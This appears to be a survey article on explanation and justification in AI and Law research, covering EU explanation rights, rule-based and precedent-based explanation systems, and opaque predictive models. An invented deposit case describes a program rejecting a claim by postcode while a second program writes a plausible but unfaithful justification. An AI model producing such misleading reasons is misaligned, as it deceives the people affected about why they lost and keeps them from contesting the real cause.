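# Explanation and explainability in AI and Law research

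## What it means to explain a legal decision

AI and Law is a research field that builds computer models of legal reasoning. For most of its history those models were symbolic, meaning that researchers wrote down legal rules, facts and past cases in a form that a program could use to reach a conclusion or construct an argument. The field's main conference, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), first met in Boston in 1987. One paper at that meeting expressed British welfare benefit legislation in logic. Another described a "connectionist" way of finding legal documents, an early relative of today's neural networks. Some researchers started from rules and logic, and others from past cases. Looking back on the conference, Bench-Capon et al. credit its single shared programme with making each group aware of what the other could contribute.

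Lawyers ask for reasons because a legal decision binds people who did not agree to it. The losing party needs the reasons to know what to dispute on appeal, and a lawyer advising the next client needs them to know whether the decision covers that client's facts. Early systems gave priority to reasons. HYPO and CATO, two programs that reasoned with past cases, produced arguments for and against a party and, as Sartor et al. note, did not attempt to decide between them.

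### Explanation, justification and prediction

A *prediction* is a statement of the outcome that a court or authority will reach. It is correct if and only if that outcome occurs.

An *explanation* is an account that lets someone understand why a system or a person produced an output. It can fail because the audience cannot follow it or because it describes what happened inaccurately. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

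A *justification* is the set of reasons that make a decision legally correct, whether or not those reasons caused it. A lawyer tests a justification against the law and the established facts, without needing to know how anyone reached the decision.

Three invented cases show how much these can differ. Suppose a statute lets a landlord keep a tenant's deposit only for damage beyond ordinary wear, and only if the landlord sends an itemised list of it within thirty days. A landlord keeps the deposit and the tenant sues.

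In one version, a program trained on past judgments correctly forecasts that the tenant will win and displays the words in the file that weighed most towards that result: "itemised", "carpet", "agency", "March". If the program only adds up word weights, the list is faithful, because those weights produced the score. But a reader learns little about why the words carry weight, and the list does not justify the result. Neither "March" nor "itemised" is a ground for returning a deposit, and "itemised" appears both in files where the landlord sent an itemised list and in files where he did not.

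Now suppose the program holds the statute as coded rules, applies them to the facts and prints a 140-step proof. If the rules express the statute correctly and the facts are true, the proof is a complete justification. A lawyer who knows the notation could check every line, but the tenant cannot follow it, so it explains nothing to her. The proof may also be a poor prediction of the judge's decision, because the judge may disbelieve a witness whose account the program treated as true.

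In the last version, a program rejects the tenant's claim because of her postcode, which correlated with losing claims in its training data. A second program then writes a fluent paragraph concluding that the landlord may keep the money because the list arrived on the twentieth day and the burns in the carpet exceed ordinary wear. The paragraph is a good justification, since every sentence is true and it applies the statute correctly. But it is a false explanation, because it leads the tenant to believe that the date and the burns decided her claim. The first program would have rejected the claim even if the list had arrived on the fortieth day.

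Human judges may also reach a result first and find the reasons later, and an appeal court reviews the reasons as written. Legal systems therefore already tolerate some difference between explanation and justification. This difference is harmful when the real cause is one the law forbids, such as a party's ethnic origin, or when people rely on the stated reasons to predict future decisions.

### The 2020 review

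In *Explanation in AI and law*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala (2020) survey how the field has produced explanations, from the early contributions to a number of current methods. They write that explanation has been central to AI systems for legal reasoning from the beginning, while the rest of AI has come to treat it as urgent only recently, as AI tools spread and lay users need grounds for trusting what the tools recommend. The review's keywords include case-based reasoning and computational models of argument, which are programs that represent claims, the reasons for them and the attacks on them.

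The paper also highlights gaps that future systems must close to give legal professionals accurate, trustworthy and unbiased decision support. It suggests that insights from AI and Law "may provide useful pointers" for explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

The historical half of the thesis is easy to accept, since programs like HYPO produced arguments and no verdict. It is harder to judge how much carries over to other fields. Law has written rules, published decisions and a long practice of arguing both sides, so a designer of legal software knows in advance what a good reason looks like. By contrast, a program that reads medical scans has no statute to cite. Atkinson and her co-authors also describe two audiences, lay users who need to trust a recommendation and professionals who need support. As the 140-step proof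 shows, an explanation may help professionals but fail lay users.

A year later, *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon et al., 2021) reported renewed interest in the explanations of traditional AI and Law systems, especially those that reason with precedents and factors, the typical patterns of fact that favour one side. It attributed this interest to the need to explain machine learning systems that predict case outcomes. Trevor Bench-Capon is an author of both papers, so this account comes from within the tradition it describes.

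### What people expect of an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades what makes an account understandable to people. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and complained that most researchers in explainable AI had relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller uses "interpretability" or "explainability" for building a system whose decisions a person could understand, and reserves "explanation" for explaining a particular decision to a particular person. Miller draws four findings from the survey, and each has a close counterpart in legal practice.

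People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil. A tenant who asks "Why did I lose?" often means "Why did I lose when my neighbour, whose carpet was just as bad, won?" The useful answer is that the neighbour's landlord sent the list late. An account of everything in favour of the tenant's own landlord would not answer the question. Litigation always has a foil, because the other side has asked for a different result.

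People also expect explanations to be selective. Almost nobody wants the complete cause of an event, and explainers pick one or two causes out of very many. The full story of the tenant's defeat includes the signing of the lease and the court's jurisdiction, but she needs to hear about the burns and the date. Miller adds that cognitive biases influence the selection. Law is stricter than everyday talk about what can be left out. A judge may write briefly, but a judgment that doesn't address the loser's best argument invites an appeal.

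Miller's finding about probability, which later writers sometimes treat as if it were a further type of explanation, is narrower than its heading, "Probabilities probably don't matter". Miller writes that truth and likelihood do matter, but that an explanation that refers to statistical relationships works less well than one that refers to causes, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation. If the tenant is told that 78 per cent of such claims fail, she learns something useful about whether to settle, but not why hers failed. Adding that most landlords in the city use agents who send the list on time would give her part of an explanation, though it would explain the pattern better than her own case. A court can still weigh probabilities when it decides what happened.

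Finally, explanations are social. One person transfers knowledge to another in an interaction, and adapts the explanation to what the other already seems to believe. A solicitor may tell the tenant that the list arrived in time, and tell a colleague that the only arguable point is wear. The tenant can reply that she never received any list, and the explanation has to continue from there.

These findings can help someone convey true reasons, but they can't be used to check whether the reasons are true or legally good. Miller is concerned with causes, and follows the philosopher David Lewis in holding that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Legal validity is not part of that history. The fluent paragraph in the postcode case is short and well chosen, and could easily be made contrastive, so it would please its reader while still misleading her.

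### Reasons for a decision, and information about an automated one

The law imposes two requirements that discussions of legal AI often conflate. The first is that courts and public authorities must give reasons for their decisions. In Europe, Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the European Court of Human Rights has long read the right to a fair trial as requiring courts to state the reasons for their judgments. These rules require a justification, set out so that the parties and a higher court can examine it.

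The other demand for an explanation arises when a machine makes a decision about a person, and it is often a private company that must provide the explanation. A telephone company can usually turn a customer away without any legal ground, so it may have nothing to justify. Data protection law instead entitles the customer to information about how the machine reached its result.

The main source of that right is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 add a right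 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital helps courts interpret a regulation but does not create obligations of its own.

That drafting started a long dispute, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the GDPR created a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied that it did not, because the binding articles required only general information about how a system works, and only the recital mentioned explaining an individual decision. Edwards and Veale argued the same year that, under either reading, a company may accurately report which inputs drove a result and the person affected might still be unable to use the report to contest the decision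 or correct an error.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the word "solely" narrows the provision further. If an official considers a program's recommendation and then makes up her own mind, the case may fall outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice limited this exception in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had said that an explanation should include both the weights of the factors across all decisions and the reasons for the particular result.

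The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the explanation itself on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent showed her credit standing as very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

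The judges held that Article 15 gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. This duty applies even when the procedure is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that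 generally denied access to protect trade secrets. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the national court still has to decide the dispute itself.

The ruling largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of a right to an explanation, but only for decisions within Article 22. It also fits the definitions above closely. The 140-step proof would not meet the Court's standard, because a full trace is not concise. The postcode program's fluent paragraph would fail too, because it does not describe what the program applied. The list of word weights might be a starting point if someone turned it into a statement of what would have changed the result. The Court's suggestion about different data is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with a favourable credit decision as the foil. CK obtained a right to an explanation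 but not to a justification, since the judgment does not require the agency to show that the refusal was legally correct.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes a little closer to the reasons for the decision. The current text, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes the article as covering decisions made by high-risk systems, but its wording refers to decisions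 of the deployer. The article does not contain the word "solely", so it also applies when a human relies on the output to make the decision.

However, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and an essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect given the GDPR. It may be most valuable for decisions that people and machines make together. Annex III includes certain systems for the administration of justice, so a court that relied on one would owe a litigant both its reasoned judgment and, under Article 86, an explanation of the system's role in reaching it.

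It is unclear when the right to explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. They did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes 2 August 2026 as the date on which all the remaining provisions began to apply. On that reading, the right is already in force. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. For systems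 intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A deployer asked for an explanation today could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it, even if the article is in force.

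## Explanations built from rules and from precedents

### Replaying the proof

In the summer of 1983, researchers at Imperial College London began turning the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). They wrote it in Prolog, a programming language based on rules of the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect a British citizen if either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. In Prolog this becomes a rule with four conditions: x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK, x was born on date y, y is on or after the date the Act took effect, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y. Further rules define a qualifying parent.

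Prolog works backwards. To show A, it tries to show B and C by looking for rules that would establish each. When it reaches a condition that no rule or stored fact settles, the program asks the user. In the published example, about a baby called Peter, the program asks who Peter's father is and the user types "why". The program then displays the chain of rules linking this question to the original one: a father is a parent, a parent who is a citizen makes Peter qualify under section 1(1), and a child who qualifies acquires citizenship at birth. Once the program has concluded that Peter is a citizen, the user can type "how" to see the rule it applied and the conditions it proved. Typing "how 2" shows the proof of condition 2.

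This replay is completely faithful and, like the 140-step proof in the deposit case, can justify the result. It also helps programmers catch mistakes in the rules. But Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery argued in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs* (1991) that it serves end users badly, because most of them do not think in chains of rules or need every step.

Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton (1993), in *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, give an example of a program's trace used as an explanation. Danny was born in the UK on 8 April 1973 and applied for registration as a citizen on 23 August 1985. To find out in full how the program concluded that he is a citizen, the user has to ask "how" three times, and the last reply includes the line "1983 = 1973 + 10". The trace gives this sum the same prominence as the date of Danny's application. The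 program also answers each question in the same way, whatever the user has already learned. The paper attributes this style to MYCIN, an early medical expert system that later programs copied.

### Labelling the premises

Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery distinguished proofs from arguments. A proof lists premises from which the conclusion follows, all with equal status, whereas an argument presents enough of the reasoning to convince a particular person. To turn a proof into an argument, a program needs information about the purpose of each premise, which ordinary Prolog rules do not record.

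Their example is a rule that X is old if X is a man, X's age is A, A is greater than 70, and X is not Tibetan. (The exception supposes that Tibetans live exceptionally long. Bench-Capon retells the example in *The Long and Winding Road* with an exception for a man who has drunk the elixir of youth.) They matched the rule's four premises to a pattern of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's pattern, *data* support a claim, a *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from data to claim, *backing* supports the warrant, and a *rebuttal* states an exception. They added a *context*, which gives the kind of thing under discussion. In the 1993 paper, the user could then move around this structure by asking questions. The questions work as follows for John, who is 80.

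| Premise | Its role | Question that calls it up | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's age is A | Data | why? | John is 80. |
| A is greater than 70 | Condition, part of the warrant | so? | John is old if he is over 70. |
| X is a man | Class, which supplies the context | presupposing? | John is a man. |
| X is not Tibetan | Qualification, the rebuttal | unless? | John is not Tibetan. |

A further question, "on account of?", brings up the backing, which for a statutory rule is the section it comes from. In these dialogues "why?" is a request for the facts behind a claim, whereas in the Imperial College program it meant "why does the computer need this information?"

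The programmer writes a label beside each premise. A second program constructs the proof in the usual way and sorts its parts by role, so the labels change how the proof is presented but not its conclusion. For example, most people will be satisfied to hear that John is 80. The fact that he is a man appears only on request, and the statement that 80 is greater than 70 never appears.

In Danny's case, asking "why?" produces the date of his application, and asking "presupposing?" produces his entitlement to register. The trace had listed both as if they were conditions of the same kind. Asking "unless?" produces the limit on absences from the country. The sum no longer appears, because the programmers labelled it as something only the system needs.

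Bench-Capon and colleagues had to use judgement in choosing the labels. Nearly every rule in the Act concerns a person, so the "class" label distinguished little, and they reused it for preconditions such as Danny's entitlement. They acknowledged that the choice of labels needed a "more principled approach". Like the 1991 authors, they judged the improvement by comparing outputs, without testing them on users.

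Danny's example also contains a legal error. Section 1(4) of the Act, which allows registration after a person's tenth birthday, covers only people born after the Act took effect on 1 January 1983. Danny was born in 1973, but the printed rule omits this condition. Both explanations accurately report how the rule was applied, but the rule itself misstates the law. A lawyer who asked "so?" would see the rule and might notice the omission, which a user could not do from the first reply alone.

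### Arguing from precedents

The Nationality Act suited this method because almost everyone knows when and where they were born. *What Makes a System a Legal Expert?* (Bench-Capon, 2012) applies the same method to US trade secrets law. Users of the resulting program must say whether the information was valuable, whether its owner tried to keep it secret, and whether the parties were in a confidential relationship. A lay user cannot answer these questions, and a lawyer would answer them by looking at earlier decisions.

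HYPO and CATO supply this knowledge of cases. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented at the first ICAIL in 1987, describes a trade secrets dispute along 13 dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case that may favour one side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret. CATO, which Vincent Aleven completed ten years later to teach law students, replaces the dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side. A factor is either present or absent. F6p, for example, means the plaintiff took security measures, and F10d means the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders. The final letter shows whether the factor favours the plaintiff or the defendant.

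The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. The one exception in CATO is security measures, where F6p favours a plaintiff who took them and F19d favours the defendant if the plaintiff took none. A case can contain neither factor if the plaintiff did something to protect the secret but not enough to count in the plaintiff's favour.

Both programs generate three-ply arguments. When CATO argues for the plaintiff, the steps are:

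1. The plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won, choosing the one that shares most factors with the new case. Factors for both sides count.
2. The defendant cites a counterexample, which is a case that a defendant won and that matches the new case at least as well, or distinguishes the plaintiff's precedent.
3. The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample, or downplays the defendant's distinction.

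Only some differences can distinguish a precedent. If the plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant can point to a plaintiff factor that the new case lacks, or to a defendant factor that only the new case has. If the new case lacks one of the precedent's defendant factors, that difference does not help the defendant, because it makes the plaintiff's position stronger than in the precedent.

The plaintiff can downplay a distinction by finding another factor that serves the same purpose (*substitution*) or one that offsets the difference (*cancellation*). CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy under more abstract ones and allows either move only between factors with a common ancestor. Bribery and deception, for instance, both come under improper means.

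### The Bribed example

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma use a small example to show how such an argument can explain a known outcome, here the output of a learned model. Bench-Capon's *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* gives the cases names.

| Case | Winner | Plaintiff factors | Defendant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Plaintiff | F6p security measures, F26p deception | F10d disclosed to outsiders, F24d obtainable elsewhere |
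| NoMeasures | Defendant | F2p bribed an employee | F10d disclosed to outsiders, F24d obtainable elsewhere |
| Bribed | Undecided | F2p bribed an employee, F6p security measures | F10d disclosed to outsiders, F16d can be reverse-engineered |

Bribed shares two factors with Deceived (F6p and F10d) and two with NoMeasures (F2p and F10d), so neither precedent is closer. If the plaintiff wins, the explanation starts with the plaintiff citing Deceived, to which the defendant has three objections.

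One objection is that the defendant in Deceived used deception (F26p), while nobody did in Bribed. The plaintiff can reply by substitution, arguing that the defendant in Bribed bribed an employee (F2p), which is just as improper. The plaintiff can instead reply by cancellation, arguing that the information was also obtainable elsewhere in Deceived (F24d) but not in Bribed. Compared with Deceived, the plaintiff in Bribed therefore has one less strength but also one less weakness.

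The defendant can also object that competitors could reverse-engineer the product in Bribed (F16d) but not in Deceived. The plaintiff can reply by substitution that F24d played the same part in Deceived, since either factor means that others could get the information legitimately. The plaintiff can also reply by cancellation that the bribery, which is new in Bribed, outweighs the reverse engineering.

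The remaining objection is that NoMeasures, which the defendant won, matches Bribed equally well. Prakken and Ratsma answer it by transforming Deceived. If bribery replaces deception and F16d replaces F24d, the altered precedent has exactly the same factors as Bribed, and the plaintiff still wins. It therefore matches Bribed better than NoMeasures does. But no court decided the altered case, so this answer depends on whether the two substitutions are justified.

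### When a precedent compels an outcome

The dialogue gives reasons for the plaintiff's win but does not show that the court had to decide that way. Theories of *precedential constraint* try to state when earlier decisions require a court to decide a case a certain way. The best known come from the philosopher John Horty, who offers two versions.

In the *result model*, a precedent establishes that all the winner's factors together outweigh all the loser's factors. A later case must go to the same side if it contains all the winner's factors and no factors for the other side that were absent from the precedent, because that side's position is then at least as strong as it was in the precedent.

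Neither precedent meets this test in Bribed. Deceived would compel a win for the plaintiff only if Bribed contained F26p, which it lacks, and did not contain F16d, which it has. NoMeasures would compel a win for the defendant only if Bribed contained F24d, which it lacks, and did not contain F6p, which it has. The plaintiff's win is therefore arguable but not compelled, and the substitutions in the dialogue are assumptions that a reader may reject. Prakken and Ratsma describe their method as identifying what someone has to accept to justify the outcome.

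The same method could explain a win for the defendant. The defendant would cite NoMeasures, and the plaintiff would object that F24d is missing and that F6p, the security measures, is new. The defendant could answer that F16d replaces F24d and outweighs F6p.

The *reason model* takes account of what the earlier court said. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a precedent in this model as a set of facts, an outcome and a reason R, which contains the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. The precedent establishes that R alone outweighs L, the loser's factors. A new decision respects the constraint of precedent if adding it to the earlier decisions creates no contradiction about which reasons outweigh which.

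R can be smaller than W, which lets a precedent govern more cases. Suppose that the court in Deceived had relied on security measures alone. The missing deception would no longer matter, but F16d would still be new, so a court could still find for the defendant in Bribed. The precedent would restrict its reasons, however. Deceived would already have established that security measures outweigh disclosure to outsiders, so the court could not rely on disclosure alone and would have to include the possibility of reverse engineering in its reason.

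### Grouping factors by issue

The Bribed dialogue includes every permitted reply, and some are much better than others. It is sensible to reply that bribery substitutes for deception, but strange to argue that deception no longer matters because the information was harder to obtain elsewhere. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* objects that replies like the second lack plausibility because they "relate to entirely different concerns", and that readers must supply the legal knowledge to tell which replies succeed. Prakken and Ratsma deliberately left this knowledge out of their model, and they suggest that a factor hierarchy like CATO's could supply it.

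Bench-Capon's remedy is to compare cases one issue at a time. The issues come from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. To win, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, for example by improper means. To count as a trade secret, the information must have been valuable and the plaintiff must have maintained its secrecy. CATO used issues mainly to organise its explanations. In 2003, Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley developed IBP (Issue-Based Prediction) from CATO to predict outcomes. IBP turned the issues into strict rules at the top level and used precedents to settle the issues below.

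In Bribed, F2p is the only factor on improper means, so that issue is not in dispute. The objection about deception disappears, along with both replies to it. The objection about reverse engineering and the substitution of F24d remain, because both bear on whether the information was valuable, but the reply that bribery outweighs reverse engineering disappears. NoMeasures is no longer a counterexample on secrecy, because the plaintiff in that case took no security measures.

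This leaves two contested issues. On secrecy, security measures weigh against disclosure to outsiders, and Deceived shows that the measures prevail. On value, they weigh against reverse engineering. The paper cites a real case on this issue, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), in which the court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade although the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it. The plaintiff in *Mason* complained of a breach of confidence, with no bribery or deception. This would distinguish *Mason* from Bribed in a comparison of whole cases, but it does not affect whether the information was valuable.

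If both precedents apply, the issue-based version forces a win for the plaintiff, which the whole-case version left open. But this result depends on two of Bench-Capon's choices. First, he disregards the uniqueness of the product in *Mason* (F15p), a factor absent from Bribed, because the relevant passage of the judgment does not mention it. Second, he departs from an earlier allocation of factors by listing security measures under value as well as secrecy, because otherwise nothing in Bribed would oppose F16d on the issue of value. According to the passage, a court should weigh ease of duplication together with the other evidence, which is weaker than a rule that security measures always prevail over ease of duplication.

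The finished explanation follows a format that American law schools teach as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). For Bribed, the issue is whether disclosure to outsiders meant that the plaintiff had failed to maintain secrecy. The rule is that security measures outweigh such disclosure. Both factors are present, so the plaintiff maintained secrecy. A reader who does not see why this matters can ask "So?" and learn that the information was therefore a trade secret, or ask "Why?" to move down towards the facts. The explanation is contrastive in Miller's sense because it starts with a factor for the losing side.

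Dividing a case into issues also makes precedents harder to distinguish. With 26 factors there are 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, possible combinations, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference between two whole cases. In Bench-Capon's tree of issues, no point depends on more than five items, so each point has at most 32 combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every point in the tree, which is less than the 180-plus cases IBP used.

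### The cost of encoding the law

People have to write down all of this knowledge before a program can explain anything. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Nationality Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December the group had a working demonstration with about 150 rules, and Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

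Later sections of the Act kept forcing changes to rules already written for earlier ones. Section 47, for example, allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone counts as a child's father can therefore change over time, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date. Once there were hundreds of rules, the authors write, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck". Amendments to the Act can require the same work again, and the Toulmin dialogues also require the premises to be labelled.

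Precedents need a different kind of work. For CATO, a person must read each judgment and decide which of the 26 factors it contains. A commentary on early work in legal search, in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012), calls this kind of annotation the "knowledge bottleneck" because it takes expertise and time. Bench-Capon analysed the real cases in his 2021 paper himself, and he warns readers not to rely on his analysis in court.

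The person who assigns the factors may also settle the point that the parties dispute. The Restatement refers to the extent of the measures the plaintiff took to guard the secret, whereas F6p is either present or absent. If the parties in Bribed disagree about whether a password and a locked cabinet were enough, the dialogues above cannot explain the answer, because someone already decided it by entering F6p.

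## The argument that a legal decision needs reasons, and what it implies for opaque models

A model that learns from data removes most of this encoding, because nobody has to write rules or assign factors. A researcher gives the program many past cases with their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes. The result is usually an *opaque model*, meaning that people cannot tell by inspecting it how it gets from input to output. It also does not produce a proof or a three-ply argument.

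The case against letting such a model decide legal disputes has four premises:

1. A legal decision must come with reasons that the losing party, an appeal court and later courts can assess.
2. Those reasons must be legal ones, stated in terms of rules, precedents and the facts that matter under them.
3. Accurate prediction does not show that a model has learned such reasons.
4. Patterns in past decisions cannot justify a new rule, and some past decisions are wrong.

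If these premises hold, an opaque model should not decide cases. It also follows that a judge who sees the model's output before making her own decision has little reason to follow a bare output such as "claimant wins, 83 per cent".

### What reasons are for

A judge who has to write down her reasons sometimes finds that the argument for her intended outcome fails, and changes the outcome. Lawyers say that such an opinion "won't write". Reasons also help the losing party appeal. Even a party with no prospect of appeal has an interest in the court treating her as someone who can follow an argument and answer it. Judges claim obedience because they apply the law, and their reasons let the public check that they do. Strzępek (2026), in *Procedural Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, ties the legitimacy of any legal act to the duty to give reasons, as a guard against arbitrary power, and contrasts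 this with AI conclusions drawn from statistical patterns that people often cannot understand.

Explanations may also make people more willing to accept a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust averaged 2.72 and 3.60. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned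 how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers think that explanations build trust mainly by making people feel respected.

People can accept a wrong ruling, however. Fewer appeals save everyone trouble if the rulings are sound, but if they are not, the explanations have led people to give up a remedy. The participants were also only imagining that they had lost. The review in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people were affected when an AI-assisted process triaged, advised on or decided their case in a UK justice setting.

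The oldest objection to the demand for reasons is that judges are opaque too. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson described deciding cases by hunch and giving reasons only afterwards, in the written opinion. The objection holds that if judges' reasons are rationalisations, it is unfair to reject a model for not giving any.

The usual reply is that discovering a decision is separate from justifying it. A court's justification can be sound even if the judge began with a hunch, just as a mathematical proof can be valid even if its author first guessed the theorem.

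This reply answers the objection, but if the origin of a decision does not matter, an opaque model could pick the winner and a clerk could write valid reasons afterwards. That arrangement loses the check that operates when a judge cannot justify a tentative decision and has to reconsider it, because the clerk's job is to find reasons for whatever the model outputs. In a case like Bribed, where both sides have a respectable argument, the clerk would always succeed. The reasons would be sound, but nobody would know why the model chose that side. Requiring a justification therefore rules out bare outputs, but ruling out this arrangement also requires faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

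### Legal reasons and lists of words

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues trained a program to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The program used text from the court's published judgments and was right 79 per cent of the time. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, objects that its only explanations were lists of the 20 most frequent words on a topic, ordered by the weight the program gave them. One list, for violations of the right to a fair trial, starts with "court", "applicant", "article" and "judgment", and later includes "January", "February" and "September".

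Bench-Capon doubts that a legal expert would expect this list or that the court would find it persuasive. Like the words in the deposit case, its items may accurately explain the score without being legal grounds.

Requiring legal reasons from an AI system holds it to the same standard as a human judge. Defenders of AI sometimes object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, since nobody asks a judge for an account of her neurons. But that account would be the counterpart of the word list, and a decision that offered it in place of legal reasons would be overturned on appeal.

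Juries are a better example for the defenders, because in England and the United States they usually return verdicts without reasons. Legal systems limit this exception. The judge tells the jury what the law is, the jury applies it to the facts, and its verdict sets no precedent. A court could conceivably give an opaque model a similarly narrow question of fact. But people accept unexplained jury verdicts partly because jurors are fellow citizens who represent the community, and a model does not have that standing.

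### Accurate networks that missed the rule

A model could still deserve trust if its accuracy showed that it had picked up the law on its own. Bench-Capon tested this in 1993 with an invented welfare benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe his experiment and repeat it with modern software. A claimant qualifies only by meeting six conditions:

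- She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
- The claimant paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The claimant is the patient's spouse.
- The claimant is not absent from the UK.
- The claimant's capital is below £3,000.
- The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated artificial cases from these conditions, each with 12 relevant and 52 irrelevant facts. He used 2,400 of them to train neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Because he had written the conditions, he knew the *rationale* of the decisions, the structure of knowledge that justifies them, and could check whether the networks had found it. The networks classified about 99 per cent of new cases correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions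 on age and distance.

This could happen because of how Bench-Capon made the ineligible cases. He designed each one to fail one condition and filled in the other facts at random, so most failed several more by chance, and the average was 4.1 failures out of six. A network that ignores age and distance will wrongly accept a claimant who is too young only if the random facts happen to satisfy the other four conditions. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues use, the chances are 6/32 for the contributions, 1/2 for being the spouse, 1/2 for being in the country and about 3/10 for capital, which multiply to about 1.4 per cent. The network rejects nearly all the other young claimants, though for the wrong reason. Bench-Capon found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of the cases, so learning the remaining two could improve a network's accuracy very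 little.

He then made a harder set in which every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent.

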